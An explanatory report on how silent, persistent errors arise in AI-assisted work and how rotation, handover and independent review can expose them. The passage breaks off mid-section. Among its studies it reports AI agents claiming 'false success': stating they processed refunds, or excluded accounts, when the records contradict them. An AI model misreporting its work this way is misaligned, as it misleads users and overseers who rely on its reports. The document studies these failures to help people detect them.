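# Finding persistent silent errors in AI-assisted work through rotation, handover and independent review

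## What persistent silent errors are

A persistent silent error is a wrong output that raises no alarm, looks correct to the people who use it, and remains or recurs because nobody has found its cause. Such errors are older than computers, and auditors, bankers and doctors worked on ways to find them long before AI tools. But an AI tool can repeat one operation thousands of times with little supervision, so a single misreading has many more chances to recur.

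On 1 March 2026 CNBC reported two cases under the phrase "silent failure at scale". In one, a drinks maker's system ordered excess production after a label change. In the other, a customer-service agent granted refunds outside the company's policy. (An agent here is a program built on a large language model, or LLM, that carries out tasks by operating other software.) A production system is supposed to issue production orders, and a refund looks the same whether or not the customer was entitled to it. To see the fault, someone had to compare the output with something outside it, such as the warehouse stock or the refund policy.

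### Silent, persistent and systematic errors

An error is *silent* when it triggers no alarm and people use the output believing it is correct. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes database queries that run cleanly but group the figures by the wrong key, and agents that say they left out trial accounts when their query counts them. When one program requests data from another through an API, the response can be well formed and carry the status code for success but contain a wrong number. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) found that an agent with no safeguard gave wrong answers in 74.0% of its tests of such faults.

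A crash or an open refusal is different, because it stops the work and somebody has to deal with it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 recorded runs of simulated customer service by eight families of models. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 753 of these, the agent admitted that it could not finish or passed the customer on. In another 616, about one in sixteen of all runs, the agent claimed to have done something, such as process a refund, but the records contradicted the claim. Advani calls this "false success". The remaining 361 failures were ambiguous.

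False success made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that this checking may explain the gap, but says that showing it would take more settings of the same kind. The labels come from automatic matching of phrases in the agents' closing messages, and they agreed with human readers' judgments in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

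An error is *persistent* when it stays in place or keeps recurring because nobody has found its cause. It is *systematic* when it recurs whenever the same condition occurs. A random slip, such as a clerk typing 60 for 30, is not tied to such a condition, so the next entry is as likely to be right as any other.

A tool used by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) made a documented systematic error. It extracts data from death certificates and claim forms, then applies coded rules to decide whether a veteran's survivors should receive benefits. The department's Inspector General found that the tool had approved at least $2.7 million in incorrect payments between September 2023 and August 2024, as Nieberg (2026) reported in *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims*. One family received $22,692. The veteran had a recognised, service-connected case of hypertension, but the death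 certificate gave pulmonary hypertension, a different condition, according to a disability attorney interviewed in WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026). A rule that treats the two conditions as one will do so for every certificate with that wording.

The attorney put the number of faulty decisions at about 8,000 out of 8,100, but some of the payments may have been correct. The 98% figure refers to award letters that left out findings or summaries of evidence that the law requires, and a defective letter can accompany a correct payment. The tool is rule-based software, not a language model, but it shows the same pattern of error. It reads a document, enters a plausible result and repeats its mistake in the next case.

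Some errors recur for months although people know about them. Starbucks withdrew an AI inventory tool from all its locations nine months after introducing it. Workers had complained that it confused oat milk with whole milk, according to SAN's *Is the AI hangover finally happening, or is something else going on?*. These errors were not silent, at least not to the workers. Another reviewer would only have found what the staff already knew, and Starbucks would still have needed to decide what to do about it.

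The line is harder to draw where people disagree about whether there is an error. VA employees have complained to Congress that another tool, which gathers and summarises medical evidence, routinely misses key details. The VA denies that the tool causes errors. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* reports that the department's own count of errors in collecting evidence rose from over 66,000 in fiscal year 2021 to over 329,000 in fiscal year 2026. The tool was introduced in December 2021 and its use expanded over the same years, which is a good reason to investigate but does not show that the tool caused the increase.

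### An invented example: the payment terms

Suppose a company signs 1,000 supplier contracts a month. An AI tool reads each contract and enters its payment terms into the accounts system, which pays the supplier's invoices by those terms. Most of the contracts count the payment period from the date of the invoice, but 2% of the contracts have a clause that counts it from the end of the month of the invoice. The tool misreads this clause every time. Where the contract allows 30 days from the end of the month, the tool enters "30 days".

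An invoice dated 3 March then falls due on 2 April in the accounts system, although the contract gives the company until 30 April. The company pays four weeks early, so it loses the use of the money for that time and its cash forecasts are wrong. The entry doesn't look odd, because "30 days" is correct for many other contracts, and a supplier paid early has little reason to complain.

Two per cent of 1,000 is 20 wrong entries a month. After six months there are

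20 × 6 = 120

wrong entries among 6,000. The tool's accuracy is 98%, and it stays at 98% month after month, which a manager could easily read as a sign of good health.

A clerk who mistyped 2% of the entries at random would also produce about 120 errors in that time, but they would be spread across contracts of every kind. Some would make the company pay late, and an angry supplier would call. Correcting one of these errors would not help anyone find the next. The first error from the misread clause is hard to notice, but whoever understands it can search the contracts for the wording and find the other 119.

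### Time to detection

*Time to detection* is the time from when an error first occurs to when someone who can act on it recognises it. If an accountant at the company recognises the misread clause at the end of the sixth month, the time to detection is six months, however quickly the company then fixes the error.

The harm can grow faster than the number of errors, because other work builds on the wrong output. Suppose that each supplier in the example sends one invoice a month, starting in the month of the contract, and that all the contracts stay in force. The company pays 20 invoices on the wrong date in the first month, 40 in the second and 120 in the sixth, for a total of 420 over the six months. After *n* months there are 20*n* wrong entries but 10*n*(*n* + 1) wrong payments. If the errors go undetected for a year instead of six months, the wrong entries double to 240, while the wrong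 payments nearly quadruple to 1,560. Someone can correct an entry in a minute, but the company cannot get back the weeks in which it might have used the money.

The harm a silent error does depends on how the work is used later. If somebody reads a wrong summary once and throws it away, the harm goes no further. In AI development, work is usually reused heavily. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) cites Sambasivan and colleagues' work on "data cascades", in which teams undervalue data preparation and the models that depend on the data later fail.

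*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) provides one of the few detailed records of how long silent errors last in practice. It studies a personal-assistant system that Wu built and runs, with about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures during which every automated indicator stayed green. They lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and detection took 10 to 100 times as long as repair. In roughly 70% of cases, the *discovery channel*, meaning the route by which an error comes to notice, was a person reading the system's output as an ordinary user and finding, for instance, that a digest looked shallow.

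These figures come from one system, and Wu classified the failures with help from Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, but without independent judges. The tests did poorly partly because the collection excluded failures that a test caught at once. The 60-day case, a backup that could not write to its disk, includes weeks when Wu was already testing one wrong explanation after another, so it combines detection time with diagnosis time. Still, the finding that detection takes far longer than repair is expected for errors that give nobody a reason to look.

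Many people can notice that something is wrong before anyone who can act recognises the error. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained about its quality for six weeks in spring 2026. The cause was three unrelated changes to the product, each affecting different users on a different schedule, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). One change, made on 26 March, was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. A bug kept clearing it on every later turn, which made the model seem forgetful (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic had resolved all three problems by 20 April.

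Something similar had happened in August 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The first of three overlapping bugs appeared on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. On 29 August, a change in how the company distributed traffic raised that share. Some users then had trouble while others saw normal performance, so their reports conflicted. A complaint that answers have become worse also doesn't identify which answers are wrong or why.

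Some errors bring no complaints and leave no records. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of a system that scores transactions for risk. A transaction that should score 0.85 scores 0.62 because some of the data are out of date, so it falls below the threshold for review. Because the system doesn't flag the transaction, there is no case file or record of the outcome, and an auditor who starts from the case files will never find it.

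For the same reason, counts of AI errors are weak evidence about silent ones. IBM (2026), which sells products for controlling AI systems, surveyed 2,000 technology executives. They reported that their organisations had an average of 54 incidents in the past year in which an AI agent did something unintended or harmful that a person had to correct. This count excludes errors that nobody has corrected, so an organisation that is slow to detect its errors may report fewer. Wu's collection also excludes failures that are still silent, as Wu points out.

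### Errors that nobody hides

An error can stay silent without anyone keeping a secret. In the contract example, the tool's supplier does not know of the misread clause, the clerk sees an ordinary entry, and the manager sees 98%. In nearly every failure, Wu found a "concealer", the study's term for a technical condition such as a status file that reads "ok" whatever has happened. Someone may learn of an error and deliberately keep quiet about it, but showing this requires evidence of what the person knew and did, which the error's age does not provide.

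### Rotation, handover and independent review

If everyone who handles an incorrect output believes it is correct, more of the same attention is unlikely to expose the error, so the way the work is organized has to change.

*Rotation* is a planned change of the person who does or checks a task. A new clerk in the accounts department, for example, may have worked with end-of-month terms elsewhere and wonder why the system never shows any.

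*Handover* is the transfer of unfinished or continuing work to someone else, along with its information and responsibility. In a handover, the change is in the information passed on. The departing clerk has to explain what had been habit and, while writing down how the tool treats each kind of clause, may find that nobody ever checked this one. Rotation normally involves a handover, but a handover also happens when someone resigns without warning.

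*Independent review* is a check by a person or system that did not produce the work and does not rely on the producer's reasoning. It changes how the work is checked without requiring anyone to change jobs. A reviewer who works out the due dates from the text of the contracts has a fair chance of finding the clause, but one who only scans the list of entries for something strange will see the same "30 days" as everyone else.

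## How AI tools produce errors that raise no alarm

The tool misread the wording of the payment clause and entered the wrong date in the correct format. The accounts system accepted the entry because it checks the format but doesn't compare the date with the contract. The payment run then used that date. Other silent errors develop in much the same way, though their triggers vary widely.

### Where the fault enters

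An input can cause an error without looking faulty. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) tested four mainstream systems that process documents with LLMs, giving them the same content in four file formats. Changing only the format flipped many of the decisions and shifted the evidence behind them. Suppose a bank receives most loan applications as PDFs and a few as Word files. If its tool reads Word files badly, the error will recur with every Word file, and a clerk who compares the text of two applications will find no reason for the different outcomes.

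An instruction can do similar damage. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic tried to make Claude Code less wordy by adding a line to its standing instructions, limiting the text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers later removed the instructions line by line and ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. A shorter answer gives the user no hint that the code has also become slightly worse.

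An AI tool's answers can also get worse without any change by the customer, because the supplier has changed the model or the servers that run it. If the supplier doesn't announce the change, the customer doesn't know what date to start checking from.

### Output in the right format

Older software often stops when it receives something it cannot process. A language model usually returns an answer anyway, and the answer reads well.

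*WordEval* (2026) tested recent models on editing tasks in Microsoft Word, checking whether they made the requested change and left the rest of the document intact. Claude Opus 5 failed 83 cases. In 59 of them it delivered a valid Word file with a wrong edit, and in the other 24 it delivered no file. Gemini 3.8 Flash, by contrast, delivered no file in 41.7% of all its cases. Somebody will notice a missing file, but a user could accept a valid file with a wrong edit and pass it on.

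Many of the errors were small, however. In 39% of the 59 wrong files, the requested object was present but had the wrong setting, such as the wrong numbering style for footnotes. Only four files had errors that *WordEval* classed as wrong content.

### Checks on form

It is easy to check whether a file opens or a field contains a date, but checking whether the date is right takes much more work because someone or something has to read the contract correctly.

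LaTeX, the typesetting program that many scientists use, can produce a PDF even when a formula has an error that stops it from typesetting correctly. *PatchWrite* (2026) points out that a publishing script that only checks for a PDF will therefore let broken formulas through. Also checking the program's error log would catch these, but not a formula that typesets correctly and contains the wrong number.

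Software tests compare an output with an expected answer, but the person who writes the test may share the programmer's mistake. In one of Wu's cases, a function searched several places for a registry file, but the live system kept the file somewhere else, so the component ran without its filter for five days. The tests passed throughout because the test files were in the places the function searched.

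Stricter checks on form can block correct work, which limits how far a team can tighten them. *Agent Mesh* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating AI agents, reports that an automatic check rejected 16 attempts to write code across four services, although the code followed the documentation of the framework it used.

### Reuse

Correcting an output does not correct what people have already derived from it. If someone corrects a study's sample size from 200 to 180, a later sentence about "100 people, half the sample" is also wrong, although it never mentions 200.

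*EditPropBench* (2026) tested whether models can carry a change in a scientific manuscript through to the statements that depend on it. It separately scored 461 harder statements from 89 manuscripts, where the dependence was implicit or freely worded and search-and-replace would miss it. Five systems scored between 0.148 and 0.705 on these, so even the best missed roughly 30%. Asking the best model to plan its changes before making them lowered its score to 0.555. Someone who finds a silent error and has an AI tool correct it may therefore leave related errors in a document that colleagues now believe is correct.

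### Twenty edits to one document: DELEGATE-52

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how errors build up when a user repeatedly hands the same document to a model. The researchers work at Microsoft Research, which released their test, DELEGATE-52, in April 2026. The test covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, crystallography files and sheet music.

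Marking an edited document normally takes an expert who knows what the right result looks like. Laban and colleagues avoided this by choosing edits that have an exact reverse. One task uses the ledger of a non-profit organisation. The model first splits it into separate files by category of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it receives those files and an instruction to merge them in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. With *s* for the original document and *M* for the model, one round trip is

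*t* = *M*(*s*; forward instruction)

*ŝ* = *M*(*t*; reverse instruction)

score = similarity of *s* and *ŝ*, from 0 to 100%

Each kind of document has its own program, which breaks both versions into parts and compares them. In a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

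The main experiment ran 19 models through ten consecutive round trips, or 20 interactions. The originals were real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the model also received related documents it did not need. The table shows the scores of six models and the share of runs in which the score fell by 10 points or more in at least one round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 interactions | Runs with a drop of 10 points or more |
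|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

On average, the top three models lost 25% and all 19 lost about half. The 25% is strictly a loss on a weighted scale, on which one badly wrong quantity can count for more than several lost lines, although Laban and colleagues describe it as corrupted content.

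Python code was the exception. Seventeen of the 19 models scored at least 98% on it after 20 interactions, the level at which Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. This fits earlier findings that models do best where developers can score answers automatically during training. A firm whose programmers are happy with a model therefore still knows little about how well it will handle the firm's ledgers.

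Although the average scores fall steadily, a document usually came through several round trips almost unharmed and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one. These large failures made up at least 80% of the total loss for every model. Early checks are therefore a poor guide to later errors. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of runs had a large failure in the first round trip and 38.1% had one by the end. Among runs with no large failure in the first round trip, roughly a third had one later, which a user who had stopped checking would have missed. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after the first round trip. If they had lost as much in every later round trip, both would have ended near 40%, but one ended at 48% and the other at 64%.

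Better models also made errors that are harder to see. For the weaker models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss, and someone may notice that a document has become shorter. For the two Claude models, missing content accounted for only 22% to 27%, and the rest came from content that was still there but wrong.

Another model may not be a reliable checker. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 rate how closely pairs of documents matched in meaning. On the harder pairs, where both documents were about the same length, its ratings explained less than 25% of the variation in the scores from the specialised programs. The model judges tended to rate damaged documents too highly because those documents still looked much like the originals.

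Giving the models tools did not help either. When Laban and colleagues let four GPT models read and write files and run code, final scores fell by about 6 points on average, and by 3 for GPT 5.4. The models mostly kept writing out files themselves instead of using code, and with the tools they had two to five times as much text to read. The tools were basic, however, and Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* stresses that they do not represent commercial systems, which may add checking steps and field-specific software. The same note calls DELEGATE-52 a stress test, and puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34%, compared with less than 1% for Python.

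The method has other limits. Few people ask for an edit and then for its exact reverse, and the researchers can't tell from a low score which of the two steps went wrong. Nobody looks at the document between steps, although a real user might notice a mangled file and start again. When the researchers repeated one edit and its reverse ten times, instead of mixing tasks, the final scores were about 20 points higher, so a clerk who always asks for the same change should expect less damage than the headline figure. But some scores may be too high, because the models carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six, and a half-done edit is easier to reverse.

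The models in the test are from March 2026 or earlier. Scores rose from 14.7% for GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, so the 25% figure is a poor estimate for current models. *WordEval* covers newer models, but its results cannot replace that figure because it scores whether an edit is correct rather than what remains of a document after 20 edits. Its results do show that models still produce valid files with wrong contents.

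### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

DELEGATE-52 measures damage under controlled conditions, and its designers knew where to look for it. Wu's record of a personal-assistant system covers unplanned failures. Wu sorted the 22 incidents into five classes by how each error escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | How the error escapes notice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment quirks | 1, plus 6 smaller events | The program works on the developer's machine but not on the one that runs it | A text tool on the live machine stopped at an invalid character, which disabled the monitoring script for seven days |
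| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | Code and tests share an assumption that reality breaks | A program found the title by counting lines, the model left out a line, and users got a row of separator characters as a title |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | The error message disappears or loses its cause on the way | A used-up quota reached the user as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
| Fabrication | 4 | A model turns stray text into a believable story | A digest announced a software release that had never happened |
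| Omitted steps and blind instruments | 8 | Somebody forgets a step, or the diagnostic tool itself fails | A finished daily job never ran, because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Anyone who runs large computer systems would recognize four of the classes. Wu considers fabrication specific to language models and coined the term "fail-plausible" for it, meaning that the system turns an internal error into output that is coherent and suitable but false.

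In the clearest case, a nightly job had a model pick out notable points from about 290 notes and a second model call combine them into a digest. A malformed character in a web page cut a request short, so the server returned an error, "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". The logging function wrote this message to the channel that carried the results, and the job stored it as if it were a result. The second call then received a batch of error messages with instructions to find themes connecting them. It produced a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), which the system sent out as a routine digest. The most important fix was a single redirection in the code that kept log messages out of the results.

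Wu divides the cause of nearly every incident into three layers. The *trigger* is the outside event that starts it, here the malformed character. The *amplifier* is the design flaw that spreads it, here the shared channel for logs and results. The *concealer* is whatever keeps people from noticing it. Removing the malformed character would have repaired one digest, but more will come from the web. According to Wu, every error that came back had been repaired only at the trigger. In one case, Wu fixed a missing line of code in one place, and two days later an automated tool copied the same omission into eight scripts.

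How long an error stayed silent depended much more on where it was than on how complicated the code was. Errors inside a single program tended to surface at its next run or in a test. The long-lived ones were in the interactions between parts that each worked as designed. The shortest silence lasted 13 hours and began when the agent saved notes in a file whose name the system reserved for control signals. The model then answered every message with only a code, another component stripped the code out, and the user received nothing. In the 60-day backup failure, the security rule that blocked the backup also blocked the tools Wu was using to investigate. Those tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal.

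Because a person reading the output had found roughly 70% of the failures, Wu eventually set aside 30 minutes a week to read it as a user would, with no programming allowed. These sessions continued to find more failures than the automated checks did. Wu concedes that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator. A busy recipient who has never seen a good digest would probably find fewer failures.

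The class counts are weaker still, because Claude helped Wu sort the incidents after helping to build the system and write the incident reports. *Agent Mesh* drew on a log of 147 incidents but gave no breakdown by class, because the people who had diagnosed the incidents would have had to assign the classes, and the result would "measure our labelling more than the system". By that standard, other organisations can learn very little about their own systems from Wu's finding that eight of 22 incidents involved omitted steps or blind instruments. The individual chains of cause and effect are better evidence, because Wu has published the reports and the code, and others can check them.

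### Faults on the supplier's side

Wu could read every log in the system, but a company that rents a model from a supplier cannot, and may know only that the answers seem worse. The three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025 show how long such a fault can last, even when the supplier is a leading AI developer.

The longest-lasting fault, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it misrouted 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the fault had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so an affected user could get poor answers repeatedly. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September and expected it to reach the last of the cloud platforms by 18 September.

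A second fault was much easier to see. From 25 August to 2 September, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The remaining bug was in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip. It sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. They reversed the change on 4 September for one model and on 12 September for another. The bug was hard to diagnose because the same question could get a good answer once and a bad one the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

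Anthropic had benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and it tried changes on small groups of users first. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a task could still end in a correct answer. Their results also varied too much from run to run for a small decline to stand out. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, so the bad answers were harder to find and reproduce. At first, nobody connected the surge of complaints on 29 August with a routine-looking change that day in how traffic was distributed.

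Users noticed the errors first and began to report them in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual complaints until late in the month, when it opened an investigation. *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public log of the incident, announced on 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, that engineers had found the root causes and put remedies in place. Many users could see that the answers were poor, but the errors were silent to the company's monitoring and probably also to users who took a slightly worse answer for a normal one.

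The Claude Code problems of spring 2026 followed a similar course, although Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations after the first case. One of the three changes was a deliberate tradeoff. On 4 March the company lowered the tool's default amount of reasoning because long delays made it seem frozen, and it told users about the change. It reversed the decision on 7 April after they objected. The bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, by contrast, was an error, and it lasted 15 days. According to Anthropic, it had passed several human and automated reviews, as well as unit tests, end-to-end tests and the staff's own use of the product.

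Staff had trouble reproducing the bug because it needed a session that had been idle for over an hour, and because they were using a slightly different product from their customers. An unrelated internal experiment also interfered, and a change in how the tool displayed its reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Both accounts are the company's own, and outsiders cannot check them as they can check Wu's. But in both, the company admits that its own tests missed the faults, and it credits the 2026 fixes to users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

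## Why the people closest to the work stop seeing the error

Many people who get a bad answer from an AI tool never complain. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, examined 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024 and classed 62,557 of them as failures. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In 12% the user objected, and in the other 9% the user objected to one fault but not to another.

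Users may have noticed some of the 79% of failures in which they gave no sign of it. In the most common pattern the user stopped writing, and someone who gives up on a bad answer may know that it is bad. In 63% of all conversations the user sent only one message, and so had no later message in which to object. Among failures in longer conversations, the share without a sign falls to 50%.

The labels are also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 assigned them from short reports on each conversation, not from the conversations themselves. GPT-5.4 agreed with 94% of its labels, but it read the same reports. When both models worked from the transcripts alone, agreement fell to 86%. Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single messages. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still labelled invisible. But no user saw the new answers,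 so nobody could complain about them.

The "confidence trap" pattern in the study, in which the model states something false with certainty and the user accepts it, closely matches a silent error. Users can accept the false answer for different reasons. Some don't check it, some check it but miss the fault, and others see the faulty part but think it's correct because they don't know the right answer. It is rarely possible to tell from a chat log which of these happened, but experiments and accident investigations can help to distinguish them.

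### Trusting a tool that is usually right

Research on this problem began in aviation, long before language models. *Automation complacency* is monitoring an automated system less closely than one should. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, links complacency to cases where the system fails to give advice, and bias to cases where it gives wrong advice.

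Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the early experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A clerk with a pile of disputed invoices will therefore tend to leave the payment terms to the tool, which seems to work without help.

Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens when a system that people have come to trust makes mistakes. In their experiment, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but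 their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

Wrong suggestions account for only part of that gap, because the comparison is with cases where a correct suggestion helped. The experiment also had no group that started without the ten correct suggestions, so it can't show how much starting with them contributed. Users would probably soon stop trusting a tool that is wrong in 30% of cases.

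In a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025, physicians trained in AI received diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o and could choose whether to use it. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (KAUST, 2026), the announcement of a research talk, reports that when the model gave a confident but wrong diagnosis, accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than that of unassisted physicians. But according to the trial's own abstract, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the comparison group received error-free AI advice. If the abstract is right, the 14 points include the loss of useful help, as does the gap in the mammogram study.

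A trial with pathologists was more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested a specialised image model, not a language model, and each pathologist worked both with and without it. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), and in 12 of those the pathologist had adopted a wrong prediction. The pathologists adopted about one in ten of the model's errors, so the harm was small mainly because the model was wrong in only 120 observations.

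Checking a tool's sources does not always protect people either. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI assistant's answers with citations, judged whether the citations supported them, and could revise their own answers. Overall, the assistant raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

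In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the wrong one, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These physicians had looked at evidence that the tool had chosen. The numbers are small, and the citations were not randomly assigned. Physicians already persuaded by the answer may also have judged its sources more favorably.

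### Rare errors

People miss what they are looking for more often when it seldom appears. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

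How often each kind of target appears matters, as well as how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who regularly catches common errors may therefore still be poor at catching unusual ones.

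The effect has also been shown to influence trained radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In one study, researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers under these conditions, according to HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

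Researchers disagree about why people miss targets. Searchers may give up too early, or they may look at the target and fail to register it. In some experiments, people had noticed the target but pressed the "absent" key out of habit, and they corrected many of their mistakes when given the chance. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues against the explanation that people stop too soon when they search moving displays.

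Slowing people down should help if they stop searching too early, but it may do little if they don't recognise what they are looking at. Wolfe and colleagues later tried several remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that raised detection was mixing in short bursts with many targets and telling the searchers how they had done, but it also produced more false alarms. An accounts department that tried this would have to accept more staff queries about correct entries.

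### Familiar text

Many writers believe they proofread their own work badly, and two experiments from 1993 support them. Participants spent 30 minutes writing an essay on student life. Twenty minutes later, they looked for errors, such as "student like" for "student life", in their own essay or someone else's. They found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by others. But if they had first read a correct version of another person's essay, they found more errors in it than in an unfamiliar one.

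So familiarity can help as well as harm. A second experiment, with a two-week gap, suggested that authors do badly because they know their text extremely well, not because of anything special about having written it. Someone who knows a sentence that well can read what should be there instead of what is there.

The clerk who set up the contract tool and has read its entries every day since may be in a similar position. The comparison is limited, because the participants were looking for slips that any of them would have recognised in a stranger's essay, and a wrong payment date does not look like a slip. The helpful preview was also free of errors, whereas an AI tool's summary, read before the contract, may contain the error. The experiments did not test that case.

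### Anomalies that become normal

An error can also persist when everybody has seen it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite a known problem with its O-rings, the seals in the joints of its booster rockets. The seals had eroded on earlier flights. Engineers tried repairs, including a heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle kept returning safely. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA came to regard the erosion as an acceptable risk. Vaughan's 1996 book on the launch made the term "normalization of deviance" widely known.

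The process took years. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that when a flight with little or no damage followed one with more, engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Other incidents were so unusual that nobody expected them to happen again. When damage occurred often enough, engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before the accident, and each safe return seemed to confirm that the engineers had judged the risk correctly.

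Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after a piece of foam struck it. Foam had come off on earlier flights too, and a few days after the accident the programme's manager said of the foam loss, "We were comfortable with it."

According to Vaughan, everyone at NASA knew about both problems, so individuals had not kept the bad news from their superiors. They disagreed with later investigators about what the problems meant. NASA had a formal four-level review to challenge the engineers' risk assessments before each launch, but the reviewers depended on the project teams for information and analysis, so they ended up approving the pattern.

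These two case studies work backwards from disasters, so they can't show how often a tolerated anomaly leads to harm. The shuttle had anomalies on every mission, and most destroyed nothing. NASA also stopped flights over faults it considered a clear danger, such as a cracked fuel duct. The official investigation of the Columbia accident reached much the same conclusions as Vaughan, but she was on its staff, so its agreement is not independent support.

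Something similar could happen in the accounts department. The early payments take more cash out of the account than forecast. The finance team might ask why in the first month, but if the gap returns every month, somebody may add it to the forecast. The forecast then matches the payments, which removes the only visible sign that the clause was misread.

### Why more checking may not find the clause

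Suppose that a clerk picks some of the tool's entries at random each month and compares them with the contracts. Let *p* be the share of entries that are wrong, *d* the chance that the clerk recognises a wrong entry when looking at it, and *n* the number of entries compared so far. The chance that the error is still undetected is

(1 − *pd*)^*n*

In the example, *p* is 0.02. The table shows the chance that the error survives six months for three values of *d*. The first is for a clerk who recognises every wrong entry. The second is for one who misses 30% of them, as Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of rare tools. The third is for one who doesn't know that terms counted from the end of the month need a different entry.

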